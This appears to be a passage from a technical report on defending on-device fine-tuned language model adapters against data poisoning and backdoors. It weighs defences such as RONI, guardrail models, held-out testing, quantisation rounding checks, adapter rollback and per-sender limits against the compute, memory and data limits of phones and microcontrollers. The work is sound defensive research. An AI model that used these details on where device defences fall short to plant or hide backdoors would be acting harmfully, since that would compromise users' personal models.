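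Migrating with public prompts instead of stored inputs might keep a backdoor out of the new adapter, but it takes longer, uses more battery and lowers accuracy. For one upgrade of a model with 4 billion parameters, migration with stored inputs took 38 minutes and about 20% of the battery. With public prompts it took about two hours and an estimated 60%, and the new adapter was about 3 points less accurate. Researchers could easily test whether public prompts give any protection by planting a known backdoor in an old adapter, migrating it both ways and comparing the attack success rates.

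### Defences that a device can't run

Some defences need too much computation for a phone, such as RONI, which trains small models with and without each new example. Applied to the iPhone history with sets of 20 records and five repetitions, RONI would process about 22 million tokens. At the speed and energy use that Geyko and colleagues measured, the extra training alone would take about 66 hours and 17 full battery charges.

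Other defenses need too much memory. A guardrail model with 8 billion parameters takes at least 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it would hardly fit beside the personal model under a 6 GB limit. The phone could send its answers to a larger model on a server, but this would give up the privacy that on-device training is supposed to provide.

Lack of data is harder to fix with better hardware. If the phone held out a fifth of 405 records, it would have 81 for testing. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. The user with 36 films would have only seven test records. Test records also come from the same history as the training data, so they may contain the same poison.

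Fine-tuning inside devices also lacks oversight. A company can look through the messages on which its old and new filters disagree, but no one does this for a personal adapter. The vendor can't compare one user's adapter with everyone else's unless the adapters or some statistics about them leave the phones. Most defences in federated learning depend on such comparisons.

Low precision also makes a base model harder to inspect. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) points out that most defences assume ordinary decimal parameters and don't directly work on models stored as integers. It suggests that a defender who has the original model could compare it with the quantised version and look for unusual rounding. A vendor can do this before release, but it isn't possible on a phone that received only the 4-bit model. This is less of a problem for the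 personal adapter, which phones can store at higher precision.

Microcontrollers have even fewer options. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list typical boards with 340 KB to 1 MB of memory. They write that such devices can't run TLS, the standard protocol for secure internet connections, which makes model updates harder to protect in transit. They rate the severity of an attack on model updates at 7.5 out of 10 and that of a backdoor at 4.2, and leave open whether backdoor defences could run on the device.

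A few protections do fit on these devices. A phone has room to keep several old adapters and can switch back to one. The microcontroller network in *BioTrain* has about 7,900 trainable parameters, so a copy would take only 32 KB at 4 bytes each. Deleting a personal adapter is also quick, but it loses the personalisation, and retraining uses another half a battery charge.

A phone could also limit how many records it learns from any one sender. With a limit of five, the 29 poisoned records in the earlier estimate would have to come from at least six senders. The phone trains on one record at a time, so it already computes a separate gradient for each. It could group these gradients to look for poison, as ProtegoFed does for federated clients. ProtegoFed's grouping failed on clients where most of the data was poisoned, but with 40 poisoned records out of 405, about 90% of the phone's data would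 be clean. Nobody appears to have tried this on a phone, and it would need testing against an attacker who knows about it.
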